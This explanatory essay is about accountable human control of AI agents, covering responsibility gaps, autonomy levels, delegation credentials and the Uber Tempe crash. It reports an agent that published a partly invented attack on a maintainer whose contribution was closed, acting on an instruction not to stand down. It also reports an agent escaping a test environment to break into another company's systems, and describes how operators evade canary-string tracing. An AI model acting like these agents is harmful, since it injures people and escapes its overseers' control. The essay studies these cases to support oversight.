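# Designing AI agents so that a responsible human controller always exists

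## What a responsible human controller is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to take actions towards a goal. It can read a mailbox, change a database, spend money, or write a program and run it. Some agents, called long-running agents, now work for hours or days between contacts with a human. They act through real accounts and start further agents to do parts of their work. Somebody started each of these agents, but there may be nobody who is watching it, could stop it, or will answer for what it does. One proposed remedy is a design rule that every task people delegate to an agent should have a responsible controller, meaning an identifiable person who can in practice direct and stop the agent and who answers for what it does.

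Suppose a furniture shop has 3,000 unanswered refund requests, and its support manager pays an outside contractor to clear them with an agent. The shop is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The contractor is the operator, the party that starts the agent and holds the accounts and passwords. The principal and operator are often the same party, as they would be if the manager ran the agent from her own laptop. In this example, the contractor's agent starts three sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. One sorts the emails, one checks each claim against the delivery records, and one pays the refunds. Each payment results from a delegation chain, the sequence that leads from a human through one or more agents to the agent that acts.

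Each agent also has a permission scope, the set of resources it may use and actions it may take. The paying sub-agent's scope might cover only refunds of up to $200 to the card that paid for the order. If nobody thought about the scope, it might cover the shop's whole payment system. For larger refunds, the contractor could add an approval prompt, where the agent pauses to ask a human to allow a particular action. The shop would presumably also want interruptibility, which means a human can halt the agent and everything it has started at any time. Stopping only the main agent may leave the sub-agent still making payments.

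### Three conditions that can come apart

A responsible controller must meet three conditions. The person must be identifiable, so that a customer or bank that notices a wrong payment can find out whom to call. The person must be in control, which requires knowing what the agent is doing, having the authority to overrule it, and having the time and means to act before the damage is done. The person must also be answerable, which means having to explain the result and bear some consequence if it is bad.

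Control is the most demanding of these. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, similarly divides effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. Timely intervention depends on the other three. A manager who receives a log of 3,000 payments the next morning knows about every payment and has full authority, but she is too late to stop them.

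Any one of the conditions can hold while the other two fail. Suppose every refund goes out under the login of a manager who has moved to another department. She is identifiable, but she can't stop the agent, and the shop doesn't expect her to explain what it does. Or suppose the contractor's night engineer can see all four agents and shut them down with one command, but he works through a shared account that no customer could trace to a person, and his contract puts no duty on him. Or suppose the shop, as a company, must pay for every wrong refund, but nobody there knows who is running the agent or how to stop it. The company is then financially answerable, but no identifiable person has control. Naming an employee as responsible would not fix this, because that employee would take the blame without having control.

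### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains how a machine can do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. Matthias assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the machine's behavior and is responsible for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

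This arrangement does not work for machines that learn while they operate. Matthias gives the example of an office lift system that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. A responsibility gap is a harm of this kind, for which nobody can fairly take responsibility because nobody could foresee or control it. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

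Unlike the lift, the refund agent runs on a language model that normally stays the same while it works. But what the agent does depends on the text it reads, and neither the model's developer nor the contractor has read those 3,000 emails. This makes individual payments hard to predict, so the argument still applies, though with less force. But the contractor chose the permission scope. It gave a sub-agent access to the whole payment system, so it can't very well plead that this particular wrong payment was unforeseeable. Matthias himself leaves some room for this reply, since he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

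### Meaningful human control

A third option, missing from Matthias's pair, is to design the machine and the organisation around it so that no responsibility gap arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what this requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were writing about autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" but not on what it meant. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of human responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. They extended the decision process to include the machines through which people act. This gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

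Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would behave differently, and in the right way, if those reasons or facts were different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. In the shop's case, the reason to pay a refund is that the goods never arrived. Suppose the agent gets nearly all refunds right, but only because it responds to anger, and customers with missing furniture tend to write angry emails. It would refuse a polite customer whose sofa never arrived, so it fails the tracking condition. A high score on the backlog would not reveal this failure.

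Tracing requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them accountable for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could happen with refunds. The contractor's engineer knows that the agent misreads one carrier's delivery records but considers refunds the shop's responsibility, while the manager accepts responsibility for refunds but believes the agent reads every record correctly. Tracing fails here because neither person has both kinds of understanding.

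A responsible human controller doesn't have to approve every action. A person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. Someone far from the action can be in control if they understand the system and use it only in situations it can handle. Changing the situation also helps. The two philosophers suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a $200 cap on refunds works similarly.

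The account explicitly leaves open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough, so somebody still has to decide both. If a shop tells its agent to turn down valid claims and the agent does so, the agent may be under perfect meaningful human control. We can use the concept to identify who is to blame for the policy, which is useful, but having that control doesn't make the policy a good one.

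### How much to hand over

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, takes the strictest of the main positions. It ranks systems by how far the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no influence on the program's course. Higher up, the model picks tools, and higher still it decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code, and the researchers describe the system, rather than any human, as being in control. The refund agent is one level below the top because people decide which functions exist, while the agent decides which to use, when and how.

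Mitchell and colleagues took a list of values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked what happens to each as autonomy rises. An agent with more autonomy can help in more ways and, if it is accurate, save more time. But the risks to safety, security and privacy also rise, because an agent that writes its own code can create processes outside the limits people have set. As a warning, Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and it took people comparing different warning systems to find the error. The researchers see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that people keep some control over.

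The argument is based on a reading of research and product marketing, and it includes no data on how often agents at each level do harm. It also uses two definitions of a fully autonomous agent. In the text, such an agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels leaves out the constraints, and by that definition many of the coding agents programmers use every day are already fully autonomous. The argument is easier to defend with the narrower definition, because it then amounts to requiring that an agent's permissions be limited and that a human can say no.

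A more common view is that oversight should be in proportion to risk. This only makes sense if autonomy is something developers can set, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that it is: a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. They distinguish five roles for the user. (Their "operator" is a user who directs the work personally, a narrower sense than the one above.)

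| Role of the user | What the manager does in the refund task |
|---|---|
| Operator | Handles the requests herself; the agent looks up orders when she asks |
| Collaborator | Divides the requests with the agent and can take over any of them |
| Consultant | Answers the agent's questions about policy while it plans and does the work |
| Approver | Decides only the risky cases, such as refunds over $200 |
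| Observer | Watches |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent has the tools to do. An agent that runs all day unwatched but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and is little cause for concern. A developer can therefore loosen supervision and narrow the agent's permissions, or do the reverse. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same thinking inside organisations, where an agent's measured ability informs but does not determine how much autonomy it gets. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter governance at each step towards the observer role.

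Keeping oversight proportional to risk has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to grade the risk in advance, and an $80 refund is a trivial risk, but 3,000 of them based on the same mistaken assumption are a $240,000 problem. Second, Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean either a human or another AI. The main refund agent is the user of the sub-agent that makes the payments, so the sub-agent could ask for approval every time, as its design requires, and get it from the main agent without any human being involved.

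Some people expect humans to hand over more and more decisions as AI improves. A few developers go further and deliberately release agents that have no owner. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies publicly disagreed about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument rests on an analogy with self-driving cars: once statistics show that the car drives more safely than the person, it is logical for the person to drive far less. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected society to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but also foresaw many cases where people would want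 to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both defended human agency without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, wrote that he distinguished AI that governs society, which he rejects even if it would be more efficient, from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of the second kind is "mixed", Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, and he would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI too autonomously. Axios stood by its story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and the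 Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who runs a coding agent already lets it make some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

Expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Dean Ball of OpenAI told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect a handover because they think it is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and opposes it. Some people do want a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026), who criticizes the idea, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.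 Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that.

Most of this debate is about who runs society, which a refund agent doesn't do. The car argument does apply to individual tasks. If a car drives better than a person, that is a reason to let it drive, but not to have a fleet of cars that nobody can recall and nobody is responsible for. The argument is stronger against letting a person overrule the agent. If the agent judges refunds better than its manager, a manager who keeps correcting it will make things worse.

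### What control costs

People may lose some speed, scale or quality when a human must remain in control. A fair way to measure the loss is to run the same agent on the same task with and without this requirement.

The numbers in this example are made up but plausible. If the shop's manager spends two minutes on each of 3,000 approvals, she needs 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for a job the agents might finish overnight. If only refunds over $200 need her approval, and one request in twenty is that large, she needs five hours. Putting her name and telephone number on the payments takes almost no time. So almost all the delay comes from the control condition, and it varies twentyfold depending on how the contractor arranges the control.

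Scale is a harder problem. Matthias argues in a footnote that a machine for diagnosing lung cancer is useful where there is no experienced pathologist, and that if every machine could have a human expert in charge of it, nobody would need the machine. Elsewhere he adds machines that are too fast for a person to follow or that have information the person lacks. This argument is decisive if control means that an expert redoes the work, but much weaker if control can mean a cap on payments, a check of fifty random refunds and a stop command that reaches all four agents. Even so, the manager who can do that for one contractor's agents probably can't do it for the agents of forty contractors.

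Quality could improve or worsen. The manager might notice that the polite customers are getting nothing. She might also stop reading after about 400 approval prompts and just click, in which case the shop has paid for about 13 hours of real checking and has very little control over the other 2,600 refunds. Answerability has a drawback too, because a manager who must answer personally for an agent's mistakes may decide not to use one, even for work it would do better than her staff.

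## The agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and for six days nobody could find out whose agent it was. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He documented the events as they unfolded in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

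An account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code and discuss changes. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the proposal answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Matplotlib keeps such requests for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one than he would have needed to make the change himself. The project also required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for every contribution. Shambaugh closed the proposal as a matter of routine.

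The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It searched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had invented some of the details. It linked to the attack in the matplotlib discussion and later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Meanwhile, the maintainers had decided the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

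Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, but nobody did. He reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub using a method that a reader sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours in. After that, the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. Six days after the attack, the operator published an anonymous explanation on the agent's blog. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account became inactive.

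That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site admitted it, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, but he had no one to hold accountable in the same way for what the agent did.

### What hid the operator

The operator said the agent was a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the operator's files. This is sensible security, because an agent can't leak private email if it has no access to it. But the separate accounts also meant that nothing the agent did in public led back to a person's account.

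The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company had a complete record of the activity. A company that searched its own logs for misuse might have seen only pieces of an ordinary coding job.

OpenClaw defines an agent's personality in a plain-English file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw encourages agents to rewrite the file as they go, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The tracing condition fails here because even a full confession would not establish who wrote the instruction that probably mattered most.

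The operator barely supervised the agent. They had it schedule its own work and blog about it, so they could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally.

The separate accounts and the mix of providers concealed who the operator was. The file and the lack of supervision were a different problem, since they meant the operator exercised very little control over the agent. The operator could have stopped the agent at any time during those six days and has not explained why they didn't.

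GitHub's records show the proposal, the link to the attack, the 59 hours of activity and the days that followed. We have only the operator's word for the virtual machine, the several providers, the short messages and the claim that nobody reviewed the attack before publication. The operator's post shows that its writer could upload to the agent's blog, but it doesn't show who the writer is. The agent published most of the same SOUL.md, but this is weak corroboration because it appeared on the same blog.

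Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The research and the long posts came too fast for someone working by hand, and the operator's misspelt prose looks nothing like the agent's. The 59-hour run is also good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent a short message at any point during it.

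### Credentials that name a person

Websites already have a way to let a program act for a person. When you allow a calendar app to read your airline bookings, a protocol called OAuth 2.0 gives the app a token, a piece of data that grants limited access without your password. A related protocol, OpenID Connect, adds information about who you are. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending both protocols to agents.

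In the refund example, the contractor's engineer would first sign in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is. She would then register the paying agent with the provider, and finally sign a statement that this agent may act for her within certain limits. Each step would produce a token.

| Token | Where it comes from | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| User identity token | The identity provider issues it when the engineer signs in | Information about the engineer |
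| Agent identity token | It follows from registering the agent | A unique identifier and, if useful, the agent's known limitations |
| Delegation token | The engineer signs it | References to the other two tokens, the permission to pay refunds up to $200, an expiry time and a way to revoke it |

When the agent asks the payment company to send a refund, the company checks the engineer's signature and confirms that the delegation token refers to a valid user token and a properly issued agent token. It also checks that the delegation has not expired, that the engineer has not revoked it, and that it covers this refund. The company then knows that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The token can include an address for logs, which helps the company record what the agent did and respond to anything unusual.

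In current practice, agents often pose as their users, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes, so a website cannot tell the two apart. No widely deployed token format carries a verifiable record of a whole delegation chain, according to *AI Identity* (2026), so the link to the engineer may disappear once one agent hands work to another.

Governments and standards bodies are working on ways to link agents to the humans responsible for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers for agents, with credentials that expire and that the agent cannot pass on. On 5 February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to bind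 an agent's identity to a human's, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to prove afterwards that a human authorised an action. NIST planned to test existing standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, in its laboratory and publish a practice guide with an example implementation.

The plan covers agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues excluded external agents from untrusted sources from the initial effort, though later rounds might include public-facing or individual agents. MJ Rathbun, an external agent from an untrusted source, started its 59-hour run less than a week after the paper came out.

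South and colleagues rely mainly on an identity provider that everyone trusts. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme without one. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives its identifier from the public key. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, records who owns the agent and what the owner has delegated. The ledger allows an action only if the person owns the agent and has delegated that action, the delegation has started and not expired, and the person has not revoked the delegation.

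In the worked example, Alice lets a trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes before they go through. On day 15, Alice gets an alert that the bot has become suspiciously slow, which could mean that someone has swapped the model inside it. She revokes the delegation one minute after the bot submits a $50,000 trade. The ledger confirms the revocation four minutes later, before the waiting period ends, so the trade fails. Because confirmation takes four of the 13 minutes, Alice has about nine minutes to notice the problem and act. The safeguard works only because she is paying attention, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days.

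The ledger also may not identify the human owner, since a key can show that two agents have the same owner without showing who that is. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that, when the owner uses a pseudonym, their scheme can't force anyone to pay for damage beyond money locked up in advance.

### Replaying the incident

If GitHub had required a delegation token from every agent and MJ Rathbun's operator had complied, GitHub could have contacted the operator within hours. It could also have stopped the agent's code changes, comments and blog posts by refusing one token, because all three went through GitHub. GitHub can suspend an account without tokens, but an anonymous operator can open another the next day, and verifying operators would make that harder.

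Having their name attached to the agent might also have changed how the operator behaved beforehand. They might have reconsidered the attack if they did order it, or reread the character file before letting the agent interact with strangers if they were merely careless.

The attack would probably still have gone out. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, so any sensible token for the job would have allowed it to publish posts, and none of these checks covers a post's content. Tighter permissions might have helped, but they are a separate matter from identity. Being able to trace an operator also doesn't make that operator attentive. This one knew about the angry reaction, because the agent had reported it, and replied with one line about professionalism.

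Expiry dates help a little more, because they can force some contact with a human. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a website where the least trusted agents get keys that last at most six hours, compared with a day for the most trusted. With six-hour keys, a 59-hour run needs nine renewals, the first about two hours before the attack. If a human had to approve each renewal, the operator would have had nine occasions to look at what the agent was doing. They could also have approved all nine without looking, as I'd expect of someone who tells an agent not to ask. Required approvals would also inconvenience careful users, whose agents would stop working while they slept.

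The quality of the identity check matters at least as much. South and colleagues allow a delegation to be linked to something as simple as an email account, which anyone can open under a false name. If the agent had carried that kind of token, Shambaugh would have had an address to write to, but no guarantee of a reply.

### The case for staying anonymous

People have good reasons to object to a stricter check, such as a passport, if it means showing their legal identity to every website their agent visits. Someone might use an agent to research an illness, or to look for a new job while still employed. A mob could also harass operators whose identities are revealed. Shambaugh found clues to the location of the operator in this case but kept them to himself, because he didn't think a witch hunt would help.

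The usual reply is to give the agent a pseudonym that only an authorised body can link to a person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in China that is built on this idea and was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Three of the four researchers work for bodies that run parts of the system, though they are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

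An owner first proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number but no name. The center links that number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues a credential. When the agent calls a website that demands accountability, it can then prove that its owner is a verified person or company without revealing which one. The website keeps a record of the proof. To identify the owner, a legal authority must compel the center to give up the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. Neither agency can link an agent to its owner alone, and neither could a thief who stole only one of their databases.

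Both agencies belong to the same state, however, and no technical barrier stops that state from improperly compelling both. The system does not notify people when the authorities uncover their identity. He and colleagues concede that the system would resist abuse better if cryptography prevented anyone from unmasking an owner until a set number of separate parties cooperated. They also say that nobody should build a system like theirs where courts cannot be shown to restrain the tracing authority. They leave open whether China meets that condition.

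Protecting the owner's privacy makes it harder for victims to identify the owner. Shambaugh could not have looked up the operator himself and would have had to persuade the authorities to start a legal process, which might easily have taken longer than six days. Even then, the trace can lead to the wrong person, because operators can pay or coerce somebody else to register an agent for them. A black market in verified owners is what He et al. expect, as has happened with other real-name systems.

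But Shambaugh mostly needed someone to pass on a message and stop the agent. GitHub could do both without knowing a verified owner's identity, by forwarding the complaint and suspending the agent if the owner didn't reply within a day. Shambaugh would need the owner's name only if he wanted to sue. The privacy objection to a public register of owners is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against a pseudonym with a working contact address.

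### Can open-source agents be made to carry identifiers?

All of this assumes that the agent has a credential to show. OpenClaw was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers in February 2026, and people could set up an agent on their own machine without registering. Shambaugh pointed out that no central actor could shut these agents down. OpenClaw's developers could add an identifier to the next version, but nobody could really enforce its use, because anyone who didn't want it could delete the code or keep using the old version.

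The Chinese system relies on websites refusing to deal with agents that have no credential. Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, but the pressure to register grows as more services require it. Common standards would make it easier for services to do so. In June 2026 China released seven, covering how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*).

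However, a website must first know that its visitor is an agent. MJ Rathbun was fairly open about being one. If disclosing this means extra requirements, the next operator has a reason to give the agent a human name and an ordinary account. The website can prevent this only by asking humans to prove that they are human, which makes extra work for everyone. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with these proofs of personhood. A project like matplotlib, which wants to welcome beginners, would have to think hard before asking for such proofs.

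Investigators can also trace an agent that carries no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on most capable agents sending what they read to a model on a company's servers. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number, where the agent will read it, then asks model companies to search their logs for that string within a narrow time window. A match reveals the account that pays for the model. The method found the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. For operators who filter or rewrite incoming text, the researchers hide the signal in things the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone, so that removing the signal also makes the agent worse at its job.

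This might well have worked on MJ Rathbun. A maintainer could have placed an odd phrase in the matplotlib discussion, which the agent was reading. Using several model companies makes it hard for any one of them to notice a pattern, but gives much less protection against this search, because a single match is enough. But the companies would have had to cooperate, and someone with the authority to ask them would have had to decide that one rude blog post was worth investigating.

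Even large companies could use help identifying an agent's operator. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that the agent was OpenAI's. According to Chocron and colleagues, the two companies discovered the connection only when their separate investigations met.

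The method also covers open-source models that a company hosts for its customers. It fails when operators run the model on their own machines, because then no outside company has a log to search. When Shambaugh called for rules on agent identification and operator liability, he noted that the major labs' safeguards would not help with open-source models on personal computers. Those models will get more capable. No scheme described here can find an operator who uses one, gives it a human name and never comes forward, unless the agent leaves some other trace, such as a payment.

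## A safety driver blamed for an automated car

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody could find MJ Rathbun's operator, but the police had no trouble finding the person responsible for this car, because Rafaela Vasquez was sitting in the driver's seat. She had completed a three-week training programme, and Uber paid her to watch the road. She could override the computer at any moment by steering or braking. On paper she was a responsible controller, and prosecutors later treated her as one.

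### The last six seconds

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car that hit her was a Volvo SUV with a driving system that Uber was still developing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

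| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
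| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system registers an emergency and holds back its brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had detected her early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

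Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when the pause began. By the time the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Even then it didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it would prevent a collision, not just make it less severe.

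The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory that re-enacted the crash with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

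### What the driver could have done

Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera facing her showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

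That is enough time to make her partly responsible, but she would have had to recognize the danger before the computer did. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time, and the system didn't register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. Vasquez therefore had to watch the road for the whole route as closely as if she were driving.

She had shown that she could respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

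Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made the note-taking simpler. The change also removed a colleague who could also have watched the road and would have noticed the television show.

Supervisors could also have noticed it by reviewing the video, but they rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, mostly by checking after someone reported a possible violation. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety,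 despite having no experience in safety management.

### Who answered for the death

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further reasons. She recommended that the police get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months later.

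Once Polk had cleared Uber, the conflict of interest was gone and the case returned to Maricopa County. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

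The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was only a matter of time. Her defence also said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. This conflicts with the NTSB's account, which placed her own phone in the console. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either version. The difference matters because, if her lawyers were right, Uber's own program was distracting her.

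Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Meyer (2019) reported for Fortune. But no criminal court examined the company's decisions to switch off Volvo's braking or remove the second operator.

### Why people stop watching

A more conscientious driver might have saved Herzberg, but a company can't count on having one in every car. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Engineers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle whatever goes wrong. The operator then spends most of the day watching a machine that works, gets little practice at the task, and has to take over when the task is hardest. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the operator may matter more as the system becomes more advanced.

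Automation weakens people's attention as well as their skill. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found that people get worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. Improving a system can therefore make its human monitor less reliable. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

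Vasquez broke a clear rule by watching television at work. But Uber had already caught 18 drivers breaking the same rule, so it had good reason to plan for drivers who weren't watching the road. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

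A refund agent is easier to supervise than a car because a shop can hold every payment for a day while the manager looks for mistakes. But rare mistakes are hard to notice. If the agent gets 2,990 of its 3,000 refunds right, the manager must read about 300 correct ones for each wrong one. Programmers who approve a coding agent's commands one at a time face the same problem. The shop could add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue to see whether the manager is still reading. The shop would then at least know when its human check had stopped working. Uber could have learned the same thing about its own human check from its videos.

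### The moral crumple zone

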